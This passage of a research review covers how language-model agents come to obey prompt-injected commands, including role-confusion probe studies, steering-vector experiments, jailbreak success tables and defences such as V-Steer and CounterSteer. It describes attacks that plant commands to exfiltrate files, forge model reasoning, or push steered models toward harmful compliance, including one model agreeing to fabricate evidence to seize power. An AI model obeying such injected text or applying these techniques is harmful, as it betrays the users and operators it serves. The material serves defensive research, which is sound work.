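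System prompts have a related weakness. The probes' score for the system role dropped steadily with a token's distance from the start of the input, and inserting system markers did not restore it. Ye and colleagues suggest this is why long system prompts lose priority. An operator's rule near the end of a long prompt may therefore carry less weight than the same rule at the beginning, even with the same source label.

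### From confusion to obedience

Ye and colleagues next tested whether the probe reading predicts obedience. They asked an agent to summarise a web page that contained a command to send a private file to an outside server. They kept the command the same but placed it in 212 templates that differed in formatting and in whom they named as the speaker. They measured Userness on the command's tokens before the agent wrote anything, then checked whether the agent sent the file.

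Over 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% in the group with the highest, rising nearly steadily in between. Templates that attributed the command to the user were 24% of the total but all of the top 5% by Userness. Among these templates, attacks with higher Userness still succeeded more often, so the probe detected more than the presence of a false claim.

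They found the same relation for an attack that imitates a model's private reasoning. It succeeded about 60% of the time across six OpenAI models that almost always resisted standard jailbreaks. Replacing a plausible argument with an absurd one lowered the success rate only from 63% to 60%. But when another model rewrote the text to keep the argument and remove the style of reasoning, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%, and the probe's reasoning score for the forged text fell from 79% to 29%.

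If the role account is right, wording can give the injected sentence in the inbox the authority of a user's instruction before any steering is applied. The source label would still be correct, but the model's computation of the next token would no longer reflect it.

### Does role confusion cause the obedience?

A reading that predicts an attack's success could be a by-product of whatever makes the attack succeed. Rewriting the attack changes many things besides its apparent role, so a more direct test is to keep the text the same and change the model's internal representation of the role.

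Mogford, a professional AI security tester, tried this on gpt-oss-20b with 16 harmful questions and the attack that imitates reasoning. After reproducing the main findings, Mogford steered the activations along the probe's direction for reasoning. This changed the probe's reading but barely changed the model's behaviour. When Mogford steered both versions of the attack to a reasoning score of about 0.93, the original succeeded 75% of the time and the plainly worded version 25%.

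Mogford withdrew the claim that this was evidence of role confusion being a by-product, because a positive control failed and the set-up was evidently too weak to test the claim. The control used a direction built from the difference between successful and refused attacks, which should have changed behaviour if the set-up could change it at all. Pushing the plain version towards compliance lowered the success rate from 25% to 19%, although it should have raised it, and pushing the original towards refusal lowered the rate only from 75% to 62%.

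Mogford then replaced the activations of the whole attack text, across several layers, with those of the plain version. The attack's success rate fell from 75% to 25%, but a random change of the same size reduced it just as much. Two observations still count somewhat against the role account. About 95% of the difference between the two versions' activations lay outside the probe's role directions, and the probe no longer predicted success when style was held fixed.

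Charles Ye replied in the comments (as charlescye) that the probe's directions measure the role feature downstream rather than driving it. The team's early steering results were promising but did not prove robust. The causal claim therefore rests on the template experiment, which uses what economists call an instrumental variables argument. When researchers can't change a suspected cause directly, they vary something that influences it and see whether the outcome changes too. Ye argues that any rival explanation would need a factor that responds to both role markers and claims about who is speaking, and that also affects compliance. In Ye's view, such a factor would be the perceived role or part of it.

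The argument assumes that a template affects obedience only through the perceived role. But a template could, for example, both raise Userness and make the command stand out from the rest of the page. Userness would then predict success even if only the command's prominence mattered.

A July 2026 experiment on the same model provides more direct evidence. The researchers hid a command in a web page and labelled it in plain text as coming from either a user or a tool. They used the activations of the command's tokens at layer 11 under both labels to build a steering vector pointing from "tool" to "user", then added it at varying strengths.

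Without steering, the agent almost never obeyed a command with the tool label. Adding the steering vector at increasing strength raised attack success to nearly 80%. Subtracting the vector from a command with the user label reduced success to almost nothing. The researchers ran each of these settings 50 times. A random vector, tested with 20 runs per setting, did not have the same effect. Userness, as measured by a probe at layer 14, moved with the steering.

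This is the strongest evidence so far that an internal change in the direction of "user" can make an agent obey injected text. Mogford's null result does not contradict it, because that experiment failed its own control and tested a different attack and a different direction. But the vector includes everything that the two labels change in the command's representation, which may be more than its role. The experiment also covers only one model, and *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) found the role direction tied to following injections in gpt-oss-20b but not in Qwen3-30B.

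### Information that is present but not yet used

Work on other models confirms that a model can encode an instruction's status without that information controlling its behaviour. For *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) wrote user messages that asked the model either to carry out a command or to summarise a note containing it. They varied the quotation marks independently so that formatting would not indicate which task was requested. Probes distinguished the two cases with an AUROC of 0.924 in Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.918 in Llama-3.1-8B. A classifier using only surface features such as length and punctuation scored 0.508.

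This does not contradict Ye and colleagues. The user told the model how to treat the command, whereas in an injection only the tool marker indicates this, and the command's style may conflict with the marker.

Yu and colleagues then tested whether the role direction $d$ affects which tool Qwen chooses. They took two prompts that called for different tools and, at the last token, copied only the part of the activation along $d$ from one to the other:

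$$h' = h + d\,d^{\top}(h^{D} - h)$$

Here $h^D$ is the activation from the other prompt, and $d$ has length one. The copy never changed the choice of tool at layers 8 to 16, but it changed 82% to 98% of choices at layers 18 to 22.

However, subtracting the same kind of direction did almost nothing against real attacks. On one part of AgentDojo, attack success stayed close to the original 34.6%. A direction built from the difference between hijacked and resisted runs reduced it to 21.2%. Something in the model's activations therefore does control whether these attacks succeed, but it isn't simply the direction that separates instructions from data in tidy examples. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) reports a similar mismatch for conflicts between instructions, where the direction that best separated the cases gave almost no control over Llama-3.1-8B.

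In *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) also found that information about an attack appears in earlier layers than those that control whether the model obeys it. They tested five models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. In Qwen3-4B, a probe could detect an attack from the first layer onwards. The researchers took runs in which the model obeyed the attack and replaced the activation at the last prompt token with the average from runs in which it resisted. This had little effect at layers up to 18 of 36, but at layer 24 it reversed the outcome in up to 92% of cases.

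Those were mostly attacks in the user's message. When the attack was inside retrieved text, the replacement reversed at most 43% of cases, and a random vector of the same size did equally well. Intervening in the late layers is therefore well supported as a way to control direct injection, but doubtful for indirect injection.

The July experiment worked at layer 11, earlier than Wen and colleagues did, and changed the tokens of the injected command, while they changed the last token of the prompt. Later layers could undo an early change to the last token when they read the command again through attention, but a change to the command itself would affect what those layers read. Which tokens a steering method edits probably matters as much as which layer it edits.

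### Can instructions and data be separated at all?

The experiments do not establish whether better training could make the separation complete. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) argue in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* that it could not do so in models that process trusted and untrusted text in the same way.

Their argument concerns control decisions, such as whether to refuse, call a tool or write to memory. Let $s$ be the trusted text, $u$ and $u'$ two untrusted texts with the same meaning, and $C$ the model's probabilities for each control decision. They require that

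$$u \equiv u' \;\Rightarrow\; C(s, u) = C(s, u')$$

Changing the encoding or adding meaningless characters should therefore never change which requests the model will carry out. The proof that no such model can guarantee this has three parts.

The model must recover the source of a piece of text from its internal representation. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, even the best possible guess is wrong at a rate of

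$$P_e = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - \mathrm{TV})$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. At a distance of 0.9, for example, the best guess would be wrong 5% of the time. Untrusted text must also influence the output through attention, or the model could not use it at all. Finally, one meaning has endless possible wordings, and training covers only a finite number of them. Good behaviour on those gives no guarantee for the rest.

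Much of the argument depends on the assumption about overlap. It clearly holds for single tokens, because the same words appear in system prompts and user messages and start from the same vectors. Pant and colleagues assume, but do not prove, that it also holds deeper in the network, where the model has taken markers and context into account.

They support the assumption with a measurement on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They ran 300 system prompts and 300 user messages through the model, averaged each text's activations, and compared the two groups using maximum mean discrepancy, which is larger when distributions differ more. It rose from 0.61 at layer 0 to a peak of 0.91 at layer 8, then fell to 0.76 at layer 31, so the model partly loses the separation between the groups before the output.

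The measurement is weaker evidence for overlap than it looks, because this kind of score can be well below its maximum even when two distributions do not overlap. The texts also differed in subject and style, so the score does not isolate the effect of their source.

The theorem's property also differs from resistance to injection. An email agent that forwarded the user's files however the attacker worded the command would have this property, because wording would not affect its behavior. The step about finite training applies to resistance too, but it shows only that tests on known attacks cannot prove a model safe against all others. It does not show that a particular model will fail, or how often. When Pant and colleagues tried five attack techniques on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, both models refused every time, though the attacks changed the length and framing of their answers.

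Pant and colleagues accept that some defences are much better than others and that layering imperfect ones is still worthwhile. Their theorem also does not cover systems that enforce the separation outside the shared computation. These include models with separate encoders for trusted and untrusted text, models whose control decisions cannot attend to untrusted tokens, and agents whose tool calls need approval from separate software. Systems with source marks that an attacker cannot write would also fall outside the theorem. They cite ASIDE's rotated vectors as an early example of such marks, although attacks still sometimes succeeded against models trained with ASIDE. In the email agent, a program outside the model could refuse to send any message the user had not requested, even if the model processed the injected sentence exactly as it would the user's words.

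## When stronger obedience reaches an injected instruction

An operator who strengthens an agent's obedience wants it to follow the operator's rules and the user's requests. The experiment that steered gpt-oss-20b along a "user" direction deliberately applied the steering to the tokens of a planted command. Steering meant only to help the operator can affect such tokens by accident, and it can help the attacker even when it doesn't affect them.

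Steering can strengthen obedience to an injected instruction in four ways. The boosted span may contain the attacker's text. A steering vector may act on anything that reads as an instruction. A trusted instruction may tell the model to obey outside text, so boosting that instruction also gives the outside text more authority. Or a boosted task may take weight from a rule that would have stopped the attack. A short calculation covers much of this for attention steering.

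### The ratio rule

Suppose the software adds $B_T$ to the scores of a trusted span, such as the operator's rule, and $B_I$ to the scores of the injected sentence. If the two spans start with shares $p_T$ and $p_I$ of a head's attention, their weights grow by factors of $e^{B_T}$ and $e^{B_I}$. Rescaling then divides both by the same total, which cancels out of the ratio between them:

$$\frac{p'_T}{p'_I} = \frac{p_T}{p_I}\; e^{\,B_T - B_I}$$

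Only the difference between the boosts matters. A boost that covers both spans equally leaves the ratio alone, however large it is. In the email agent, a fourfold boost to different parts of the input gives these shares:

| Text that gets the boost | Operator's rule | User's request | Injected sentence | Rule's share ÷ injected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Operator's rule | 0.174 | 0.130 | 0.174 | 1 |
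| User's request | 0.034 | 0.414 | 0.138 | 0.25 |
| Every sentence worded as an instruction | 0.091 | 0.273 | 0.364 | 0.25 |
| The whole tool result | 0.018 | 0.054 | 0.286 | 0.0625 |

Boosting only the rule gives it the same share as the injected sentence. To give the rule twice the injected sentence's share, the operator would have to boost the rule by $\log 8$, or about 2.1, more than the injected sentence.

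If a product instead boosted every sentence in the prompt that was worded as an instruction, the rule's share would nearly double, from 0.05 to 0.09, but the injected sentence's share would also rise, from 0.20 to 0.36, and would still be four times as large. An operator who measured only the rule's share would wrongly conclude that the steering worked. The worst case in the table is a boost to the whole tool result, which cuts the ratio to a quarter of its starting value. A developer might apply this boost to make the agent read the emails more carefully.

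PASTA's factor of 100, applied to every instruction-like sentence, would also keep the ratio at 0.25, but the injected sentence would get about half of all the attention in each steered head. SpotLight boosts a span only while its total share of attention is below a target. If the span contains both the operator's rule and the injected sentence, their combined share is 0.25. With a target of 0.1, SpotLight would do nothing and the rule would stay at 0.05, because the injected sentence already puts the span above the target.

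DIRECTER could make matters much worse because it multiplies scores by 100, which boosts higher-scoring tokens more. Suppose a token in the rule scores 0.1 and a token in the injected sentence scores 0.2, which gives the injected token 1.1 times the rule token's weight. If the marked span covers both, their scores become 10 and 20, and the injected token gets about 22,000 times the rule token's weight.

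These figures are for one head with fixed scores. Steering an early layer also changes the vectors that later layers use to compute their scores, and the ratio rule does not predict that change.

### From attention to influence

Attention share is only a proxy for influence, because what a head passes on also depends on the content of the value vectors. Let $w$ be the direction in a head's output that pushes the agent towards calling the mail tool and away from continuing the summary. The push from a span $S$ is

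$$c_S = \sum_{j \in S} a_{ij}\,(w \cdot v_j)$$

Suppose, with invented figures, that $w \cdot v_j$ is −2 for the rule's tokens and +1 for the injected sentence's tokens. At the starting attention shares, the rule contributes −0.10 and the injected sentence +0.20, a net push of 0.10 towards the tool call. Boosting the rule alone changes the net push to −0.17, away from the tool call, even though the two spans now have equal attention.

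Boosting every instruction-like sentence keeps the injected sentence ahead by the same ratio but raises the net push toward the tool call from 0.10 to 0.18. This can be dangerous because the larger push could trigger a call that something else, such as the model's trained caution, had only just prevented.

The value vectors also carry whatever the model has inferred about who is speaking. If the model has encoded the injected sentence as the user's words, it may follow that sentence even with a small share of attention on it. The study of automatic grading suggested that more attention to a protective rule does not guarantee that the rule will work.

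### A boosted span that contains the attacker's text

Attacker text can get into a boosted span through ordinary use. A caller may mark a whole user message for boosting, including an article the user pasted in, or the software may let the model choose which sentence to emphasise, as AutoPASTA does. When the boosted span includes attacker text, $B_I$ in the ratio rule is above zero.

The closest evidence comes from the jailbreak tasks that Guardieiro and colleagues used to test InstABoost. They boosted an instruction to answer even if the answer might be harmful, and the boost made the model comply with more than half of the harmful requests. The harmful question was outside the boosted span, so the boost strengthened only the instruction to answer.

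With the same prefix, PASTA and SpotLight almost never succeeded, so boosting hostile text does not guarantee obedience. SpotLight may have changed little, because a prefix in front of a short question probably already exceeds the target share of attention in many heads.

These tasks involved no third party, and the prefix arrived where instructions normally appear. A model that has learned the ranking of instruction sources well gives less weight to a command in a tool result, so the same boost might have less effect on such a command. The effect might be just as large in a model that barely distinguishes the two channels.

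### A vector that strengthens anything worded as an order

A steering vector added at every position affects the operator's rule and the injected sentence alike, because it isn't limited to one span of text. Xiong and colleagues tested how their compliance and JSON vectors affect a model's safety training. They gave three steered models the 400 harmful requests in the HarmBench benchmark and had a classifier judge the answers.

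Steering raised the rate of harmful answers even when the requests were not disguised. The compliance vector raised it from 2% to 38.5% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and the JSON vector, whose purpose is unrelated to safety, raised it from 0% to 11.5% for Llama-2-7B-Chat.

Xiong and colleagues then added automated jailbreak methods, which rewrite a request again and again in response to the model's answers. The success rates against Llama-2-7B-Chat were:

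| Jailbreak method | Number of requests | No steering | Compliance vector | JSON vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoP | 400 | 77% | 95% | 88.8% |
| PAIR | 50 | 10% | 20% | 14% |
| TAP | 50 | 20% | 34% | 26% |

The JSON vector's gains under PAIR and TAP are only two or three requests each out of 50, so they could be chance. The gains under CoP are much less likely to be chance. Gemma-7B-it also reached 93.5% under CoP with the compliance vector and 90.3% with the JSON vector.

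The researchers trace the effect largely to the opening words of an answer. A model usually refuses after opening with an apology and answers after opening with "Sure" or the opening bracket of a JSON object. They compared the steered and unsteered models' next-token probabilities along 125 harmful answers written by another model, and the difference was largest in the first few tokens. A small change in probabilities there can change the whole answer, because every later token depends on the opening.

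Steering also changed how the models represented the requests themselves. Suppose a model refuses when a score $w \cdot h$ is high enough, where $h$ is an activation and $w$ is now a direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Adding a steering vector $\alpha v$ gives

$$w \cdot (h + \alpha v) = w \cdot h + \alpha\,(w \cdot v)$$

If $w \cdot v$ is negative, the vector lowers the score of every request, even if its builder used only harmless examples. In a two-dimensional map of the activations at layer 30, 61% of harmful requests crossed to the harmless side with the compliance vector and 58% with the JSON vector. Such maps distort distances, so the percentages are only illustrative. In a preliminary test, the researchers reduced the damage by including harmful requests in the data they used to build the vector.

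Part of the damage may come simply from disturbing the activations. In the comparison by Guardieiro and colleagues, a baseline listed as random steering succeeded on 82.5% of the jailbreak requests, more than any method designed for jailbreaking.

All of these are jailbreaks, in which the user makes the harmful request. Xiong and colleagues suggest that steering might also damage the instruction hierarchy, but they did not test this. Their results may not carry over well to injections, because a model that resists an injection seldom refuses. McCauley and colleagues found that it usually ignores the injected command and finishes the user's task, so a vector that suppresses refusals would not necessarily weaken its resistance.

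The closest test of a vector on third-party injections comes from Russinovich's CounterSteer defence. To find a direction tied to obeying injected text, Russinovich ran many episodes in which a tool result contained an instruction. The episodes varied in how authoritative the instruction sounded, what it asked for, and whether the context delegated authority to it. The direction is the difference between the model's average activations when it followed the instruction and when it resisted.

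Russinovich tested each direction on new attacks, because a direction that merely accompanies obedience would be useless for a defence. The model had to follow the injection less often when the direction was subtracted from the tokens of the injected text, and more often when it was added. Adding it raised the rate from 13.5% to 55.8% in Llama-3.1-8B, from 62% to 83% in GLM-4.5-Air, by 14 points in Qwen3-30B, and by 11 to 22 points in gpt-oss-20b. Gemma-4-31B already followed every injected instruction in the test, so its rate could not rise. Matched random directions never raised the rate, unlike the random baseline in the jailbreak comparison.

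This is good evidence that a steering vector can make several different models obey injected commands more often. It is weaker evidence about a vector meant to strengthen obedience to the operator, because the reversed edit acted only on the attacker's tokens, while an ordinary compliance vector also acts on the operator's rule.

The effect would also depend on how closely the two vectors align. A compliance vector of length $\lambda$ and direction $u$ moves an activation by $\lambda\,(u \cdot \hat d)$ along CounterSteer's direction $\hat d$, where $u$ and $\hat d$ are unit vectors. If $u \cdot \hat d$ is 0.3, a compliance vector of length 10 moves the activation by 3 towards following the injection. If $u \cdot \hat d$ is zero, the vector causes no movement in that direction, though it could still affect obedience in other ways.

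### A trusted instruction that passes authority on

A boost can draw attention away from the attacker's sentence and still make the attack more likely to succeed. Suppose the user of the email agent writes "do whatever my accountant's emails ask" instead of requesting a summary, and the attacker forges an email from the accountant. The software boosts the user's sentence fourfold because it comes from a principal. If that sentence starts with the same share of attention as the summary request, its share rises from 0.15 to 0.41, and the injected sentence's share drops from 0.20 to 0.14.

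The trusted sentence is an instruction to obey the email, so an agent that follows that sentence more faithfully is more likely to forward the files. Under the ratio rule, this is still a gain for the trusted side.

A source label on the boosted text doesn't help, because the user did write it. Russinovich puts such cases outside CounterSteer's scope on the grounds that obeying the outside text is arguably correct when a user or operator has asked for it. Nobody checked where the email came from, which is the actual failure, and Russinovich leaves that check to separate software that tracks the origin of content.

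Delegation is often only implied. A coding agent asked to set up a project must follow the project's installation notes. If amplification makes the agent more thorough about the task, the agent may also be more thorough about every step in the notes, including one that an attacker added.

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports a failure of this kind in GPT-5. The benchmark gives agents 40 long computing tasks in a sandbox and plants commands in text they read along the way, such as files and terminal output. GPT-5 often treated the planted commands as legitimate prerequisites for the task and carried them out. It completed the user's task in 94.3% of the runs that contained an attack. The researchers did not steer the model, but the example shows that an agent can complete its user's task and still follow an attacker's commands.

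### A boosted task that crowds out a rule

Sometimes the text that protects against an attack is outside the boosted span. If the software boosts only the user's request for a summary, the operator's rule drops from 0.05 to 0.034. The injected sentence drops by the same proportion, so the ratio between them stays at 0.25.

The drop can still matter because, in the theory of Guardieiro and colleagues, a piece of text takes effect only while its weight is above a threshold. If the threshold were 0.04, the boost would disable the operator's rule (0.034) but not the injected sentence (0.138). PASTA would reduce the rule's share to about 0.003 in the heads it steers. An operator who boosts the task to get better summaries could disable the rule about sending mail, even if the attacker's text didn't change.

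A boosted instruction can also override restraint that the model learned in training and that isn't written anywhere in the prompt. Guardieiro and colleagues told Llama-3-8B-Instruct to answer as if it were seeking power, then asked whether it would fabricate evidence to remove a corrupt politician and take over the politician's job. The model refused to answer when given the plain instruction, but agreed to fabricate the evidence when the instruction was boosted with PASTA or InstABoost.

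The instruction had not mentioned dishonesty, but the test counts an answer like this as a success because it scores only how well the model expresses a desire for power. A similar change appeared on a multiple-choice question about wealth. With the plain instruction, the model chose to work unpaid for an ethical company, but with InstABoost it chose to join a group that extorts money with ransomware.

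These are single examples, and neither contains an injection. The JSON vector gives broader evidence of the same kind, since a demand for a particular format weakened refusals across hundreds of requests. In an agent, boosting a harmless instruction about tone or format could also weaken what the model has learned about ignoring commands in tool results, though none of these experiments measured that.

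### No direct test on agents

No published study appears to have tested PASTA, SpotLight or InstABoost on an agent benchmark with injected commands. The original tests used instructions to follow, facts to use and harmful requests from users. The table of attention shares for the email agent is therefore a prediction about attention, and nobody has shown how well it predicts an agent's actions.

The nearest substitute is *IterInject*, which steered attention in Qwen3.5-27B and concluded that the model obeys an injected command once the command gets enough attention in the middle-to-late layers. If this is right, boosting the operator's rule should offer some protection, because it lowers the injected command's share of attention. But a fourfold boost lowers that share only from 0.20 to 0.174, which may not be enough to bring it below the level at which the model obeys.

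Operators can also strengthen a rule by stating it more explicitly in the prompt, which offers a rough comparison with steering. Nguyen and colleagues tested five models on tasks and attacks they had chosen because agents were vulnerable to them. When they added explicit instructions against injected commands, the average attack success rate fell from 58.2% to 14.3%.

The completion rate for users' tasks rose by 42.4 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite but fell by 16.9 points for Gemma-3-12B. Still, many of these agents evidently could resist injected instructions when a trusted instruction told them to. Attention steering might protect an agent by making it follow such a trusted instruction more reliably, provided that the steering boosted only that instruction.

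### Are better instruction-followers easier to hijack?

Another indirect approach is to use the many published attack success rates to check whether models that follow instructions well also follow more injected ones. This comparison is weak evidence about steering because two models differ in their abilities and in how their developers trained them to rank sources, whereas steering changes how a single model uses what it has already learned.

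Two studies do find that stronger models are more vulnerable. In their Meta-SecAlign paper, Chen and colleagues compared three Llama models without special defences. From weakest to strongest at following instructions, they were Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B. Llama-3.3-70B had the highest attack success rate on every benchmark they show. Chen and colleagues call this a proxy study because they could not afford to train models of different sizes by one recipe, so they assumed that Meta had used similar recipes for all three.

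In *Self-Study Reconsidered*, Alimaskina, Shveykin and colleagues (2026) studied models that write questions and answers about a document for use as training data. They placed a short instruction in the middle of each passage and had a judge decide whether the answers followed it. One planted instruction was not to summarise. When the actual request was for a summary, the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model obeyed the planted instruction 26% of the time, the 4-billion model 74% and the 32-billion model 95%.

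This trend appeared only when the planted instruction conflicted directly with the requested task. Obedience to a planted demand for JSON varied from 31% to 98% across six models and did not rise steadily with model size. The setting also differs greatly from that of an email agent, because the models had no tools and the planted instructions affected only what they wrote.

Both studies mix willingness to obey with the ability to carry out the command:

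$$P(\text{attack succeeds}) = P(\text{model tries}) \times P(\text{it succeeds} \mid \text{it tries})$$

An attack's success rate depends on both how often a model attempts injected commands and how often it completes them. Suppose a small model attempts 60% of injected commands and completes a fifth of those, so attacks succeed 12% of the time. If a larger model attempts only 30% but completes 90% of those, attacks succeed 27% of the time. The larger model looks more than twice as vulnerable, although it attempts half as many injected commands. Alimaskina and colleagues think the smallest Qwen3 model stayed on task mainly because it could not carry out the competing instruction.

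Results for two other undefended models raise the same doubt. On AgentDojo, Chen and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 3.4% for Qwen3-4B and 26.7% for the newer and larger Qwen3.6-27B. But the small model completed only 43.3% of the ordinary tasks, compared with 89.7% for the large one.

Commercial models show the opposite trend. On the same benchmark, attacks succeeded 20.4% of the time against GPT-4o but 0.2% against GPT-5, and 27.9% against Gemini 2.5 Flash but 2.3% against Gemini 3 Pro. The companies' own defences may account for much of the improvement, so these figures do not isolate the effect of capability. They do show that a more capable model is not necessarily easier to hijack with a given set of attacks.

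INFUSE, published in October 2026, covers the widest range of models and finds no consistent trend. Nguyen and colleagues ran 26,220 attacks without defences against 19 models, and 19.6% succeeded on average across the models. Success had a weak negative correlation ($r = -0.28$) with scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Within families, the order varied:

| Family | Attack success rate |
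|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GPT-5-Nano 8.4%, GPT-5 26.3%, GPT-5.4 12.6% |
| Llama | 3 billion parameters 29.9%, 8 billion 22.0% |
| Gemma 3 | 12 billion 18.7%, 27 billion 13.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 14 billion 20.9%, 32 billion 25.7% |

The larger model was safer in the Llama and Gemma families but more vulnerable in the Qwen2.5 family. GPT-5 was more vulnerable than both its smaller version and its successor.

Some of the scores are uncertain. The lowest rate in the study, 3.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, came from runs that a spending limit had cut short, and the researchers warn against treating it as evidence of robustness. The table's figures are based on a language model's judgment of each run. Automatic checks for concrete traces of an attack, such as stolen files or altered credentials, gave GPT-5.4 a rate of 19.6% instead of 12.6%.

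The length of a model's runs predicted attack success better than its MMLU-Pro score did. Models that took more steps on the same tasks when there was no attack tended to have higher attack success rates ($r \approx 0.50$), perhaps because they read more planted text or persisted with more of what they read. Within a single model, though, longer runs were no more likely to end in a successful attack, so length may only reflect some other difference between the models.

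The software around the model also affected whether attacks succeeded. The researchers took 456 attacks that had succeeded in their simple test agent and repeated them in Claude Code and Codex CLI, two commercial coding agents. With the same model, task and attack, only 22.4% succeeded again.

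## Tying amplification to the source of an instruction

Steering would avoid some of these failures if its strength depended on who supplied each instruction. In the email agent, it would strengthen obedience to the operator's rule and the user's request, but not to the injected sentence. Such principal-aware steering has to rely on the source labels that the serving software keeps, because an attacker can imitate any wording.

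The software already passes those labels to the model as role markers, but the markers often fail to give an instruction priority. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) kept the wording of short conflicting instructions fixed and changed only how the instructions reached 14 open-weight models. In one test, they put an operator's policy first in the input, either in a real system message or in a user message under a heading that labeled it operator policy. When the task was to call a tool or write a file, the models followed the policy less often if it was in the system message, by 6 to 49 points across all 26 configurations tested.

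Position may be part of the cause. These models' prompt formats put the tool definitions in the system message, so the real policy sat beside them and the labelled copy came after them. No configuration showed the drop in formatting tasks, which used no tools. Training probably matters too. The two gpt-oss models, which OpenAI trained to follow a ranking, obeyed the operator's policy in 63% and 76% of its conflicts with later instructions. The Qwen 3 models obeyed it in only 6% to 17%. So even with accurate role markers, a model can still obey later instructions over the operator's policy in most conflicts.

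### V-Steer step by step

V-Steer, Zeng and colleagues' method for changing stored value vectors, ties the steering to marked sources. It grew out of Zeng's earlier measurement, on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, of how much each of two conflicting constraints added to the score of the model's next token. The system prompt's constraint added at least as much as the user's in only 6.5% of cases. When the prompt attributed one constraint to a majority of professionals and the other to a minority, the majority's constraint added at least as much in 71% of cases.

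V-Steer makes this measurement separately for each attention head. It needs two marked spans, the higher-ranked instruction $A$ and the lower-ranked instruction $B$ that conflicts with it. The software first runs the model over the prompt once, which it would have to do anyway. This pass gives the attention weights $a_t$, the value vectors $v_t$ and a score for every possible next token. The token with the highest score is $\hat y$.

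The software then works out how much each span pushes the model towards $\hat y$ through each head $h$:

$$\phi_h(S) = \sum_{t \in S} a_t \,\left(r \cdot W_h v_t\right)$$

Here $W_h$ maps the head's output back to the residual stream, and $r$ is the vector that converts the final residual stream into a score for $\hat y$. This technique, direct logit attribution, counts only what the head's output adds directly to the final score and ignores how later layers use that output.

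Next, the software selects every head in which the lower-ranked span pushes harder, meaning $\phi_h(B) > \phi_h(A) + \epsilon$ for a small threshold $\epsilon$. In those heads it changes the stored values:

$$v'_t = \begin{cases} (1 + 2.5)\, v_t & t \in A \\ (1 - 0.75)\, v_t & t \in B \end{cases}$$

The model generates its whole answer from the edited store. In a selected head, the weight of the higher-ranked span relative to the lower-ranked one has increased by a factor of 14.

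In the earlier email agent example, which uses invented figures, the operator's rule contributes −0.10 towards a call to the mail tool and the injected sentence contributes +0.20. If the agent is about to make the call, $\hat y$ is the token that begins it, and V-Steer selects the head because 0.20 is more than −0.10. After the edit, the contributions are −0.35 and +0.05, so their net effect changes from 0.10 towards the call to 0.30 against it.

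The method depends heavily on which token comes first. Suppose the agent is about to write "Here is your summary" and would call the mail tool only afterwards. The rule might contribute +0.10 towards "Here" and the injected sentence −0.20. V-Steer would then leave the head unchanged, although the injected sentence still makes the call more likely. In one of Zeng and colleagues' examples, the system message asks for English and the user asks for French, so the unsteered model's first word, "Je", already shows the conflict, but an agent's first word often won't show whether its instructions conflict.

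### Why edit the values

Multiplying a token's value by 3.5 changes its contribution to a head's output as much as multiplying its attention weight by 3.5, but the other tokens' weights are not rescaled afterward. If attention steering boosts the operator's rule by 3.5, the softmax divides every other share by 1.125, and the user's request drops from 0.15 to 0.133. If V-Steer applies the same boost to the values, the request stays at 0.15. The difference is small here but grows with the boost, and PASTA's factor of 100 left the request with only 0.025.

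A very large contribution from the rule would still make everything else relatively smaller, because each layer rescales the residual stream before using it. V-Steer also makes its edit after the model has read the prompt. By then, tokens that follow the injected sentence may have picked up its content through attention, and V-Steer leaves those tokens unchanged unless they are in a marked span.

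The gain in speed is clearer. V-Steer can use fast attention routines that don't work when steering the attention weights. On Llama-3.1-8B, each token took 10.3 milliseconds without steering, 10.4 with V-Steer and 24.7 with attention steering. V-Steer edits the values only once per answer, regardless of length, but an agent would presumably have to repeat the attribution after each tool call, since every result can introduce a new conflict.

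### Results when the conflicting words are known

Zeng and colleagues first tested V-Steer on Control Illusion, the benchmark of paired constraints that a program can check. They marked the exact words of both constraints. The table shows how often models followed the system message when each message held one short constraint:

| Model | No steering | "You must always follow this constraint" added | V-Steer |
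|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.8% | 10.8% | 83.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.1% | 11.8% | 74.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 14.2% | 31.7% | 83.2% |

With longer instructions, and with the task repeated in both messages, the unsteered rates were still below 18% and V-Steer's were between 70% and 92%. The added sentence probably does so little because it doesn't change the underlying imbalance. The researchers found that nearly the same heads favoured the user's constraint with and without the sentence.

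Choosing which heads to steer matters mainly for avoiding damage. Steering every head of Llama-3.1-8B gave slightly higher accuracy, but the share of answers that broke down into repetition rose from 0.02% to 0.29%. Steering a random half of the heads cut accuracy from 83.5% to 58.6%. Steering only the heads that V-Steer had rejected gave 5.4% accuracy, lower than with no steering.

Attention steering reached 58% to 79% on Control Illusion and trailed V-Steer in every setting. The researchers tuned both methods in the same way, but their version of attention steering applied PASTA's reweighting either to the heads V-Steer selected or to all heads, and left out the search for suitable heads that is part of the published PASTA method.

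IHEval, which covers more kinds of conflict, gives a less even picture. Averaged over its nine categories, Llama-3.1-8B's score rose from 11.4% to 38.3% with V-Steer, and to 47.6% when the prompt also stated the ranking. Some of the categories were:

| Type of conflict | No steering | V-Steer | V-Steer and a stated ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting rules, one turn | 14.5% | 77.1% | 72.6% |
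| Formatting rules, several turns | 20.1% | 64.5% | 62.9% |
| Classification or another task | 0.1% | 34.1% | 99.2% |
| User tries to force a forbidden reply | 19.2% | 58.7% | 65.9% |
| User tries to extract a secret | 11.3% | 19.4% | 42.4% |
| Command injected into a tool result | 0.0% | 0.0% | 11.0% |

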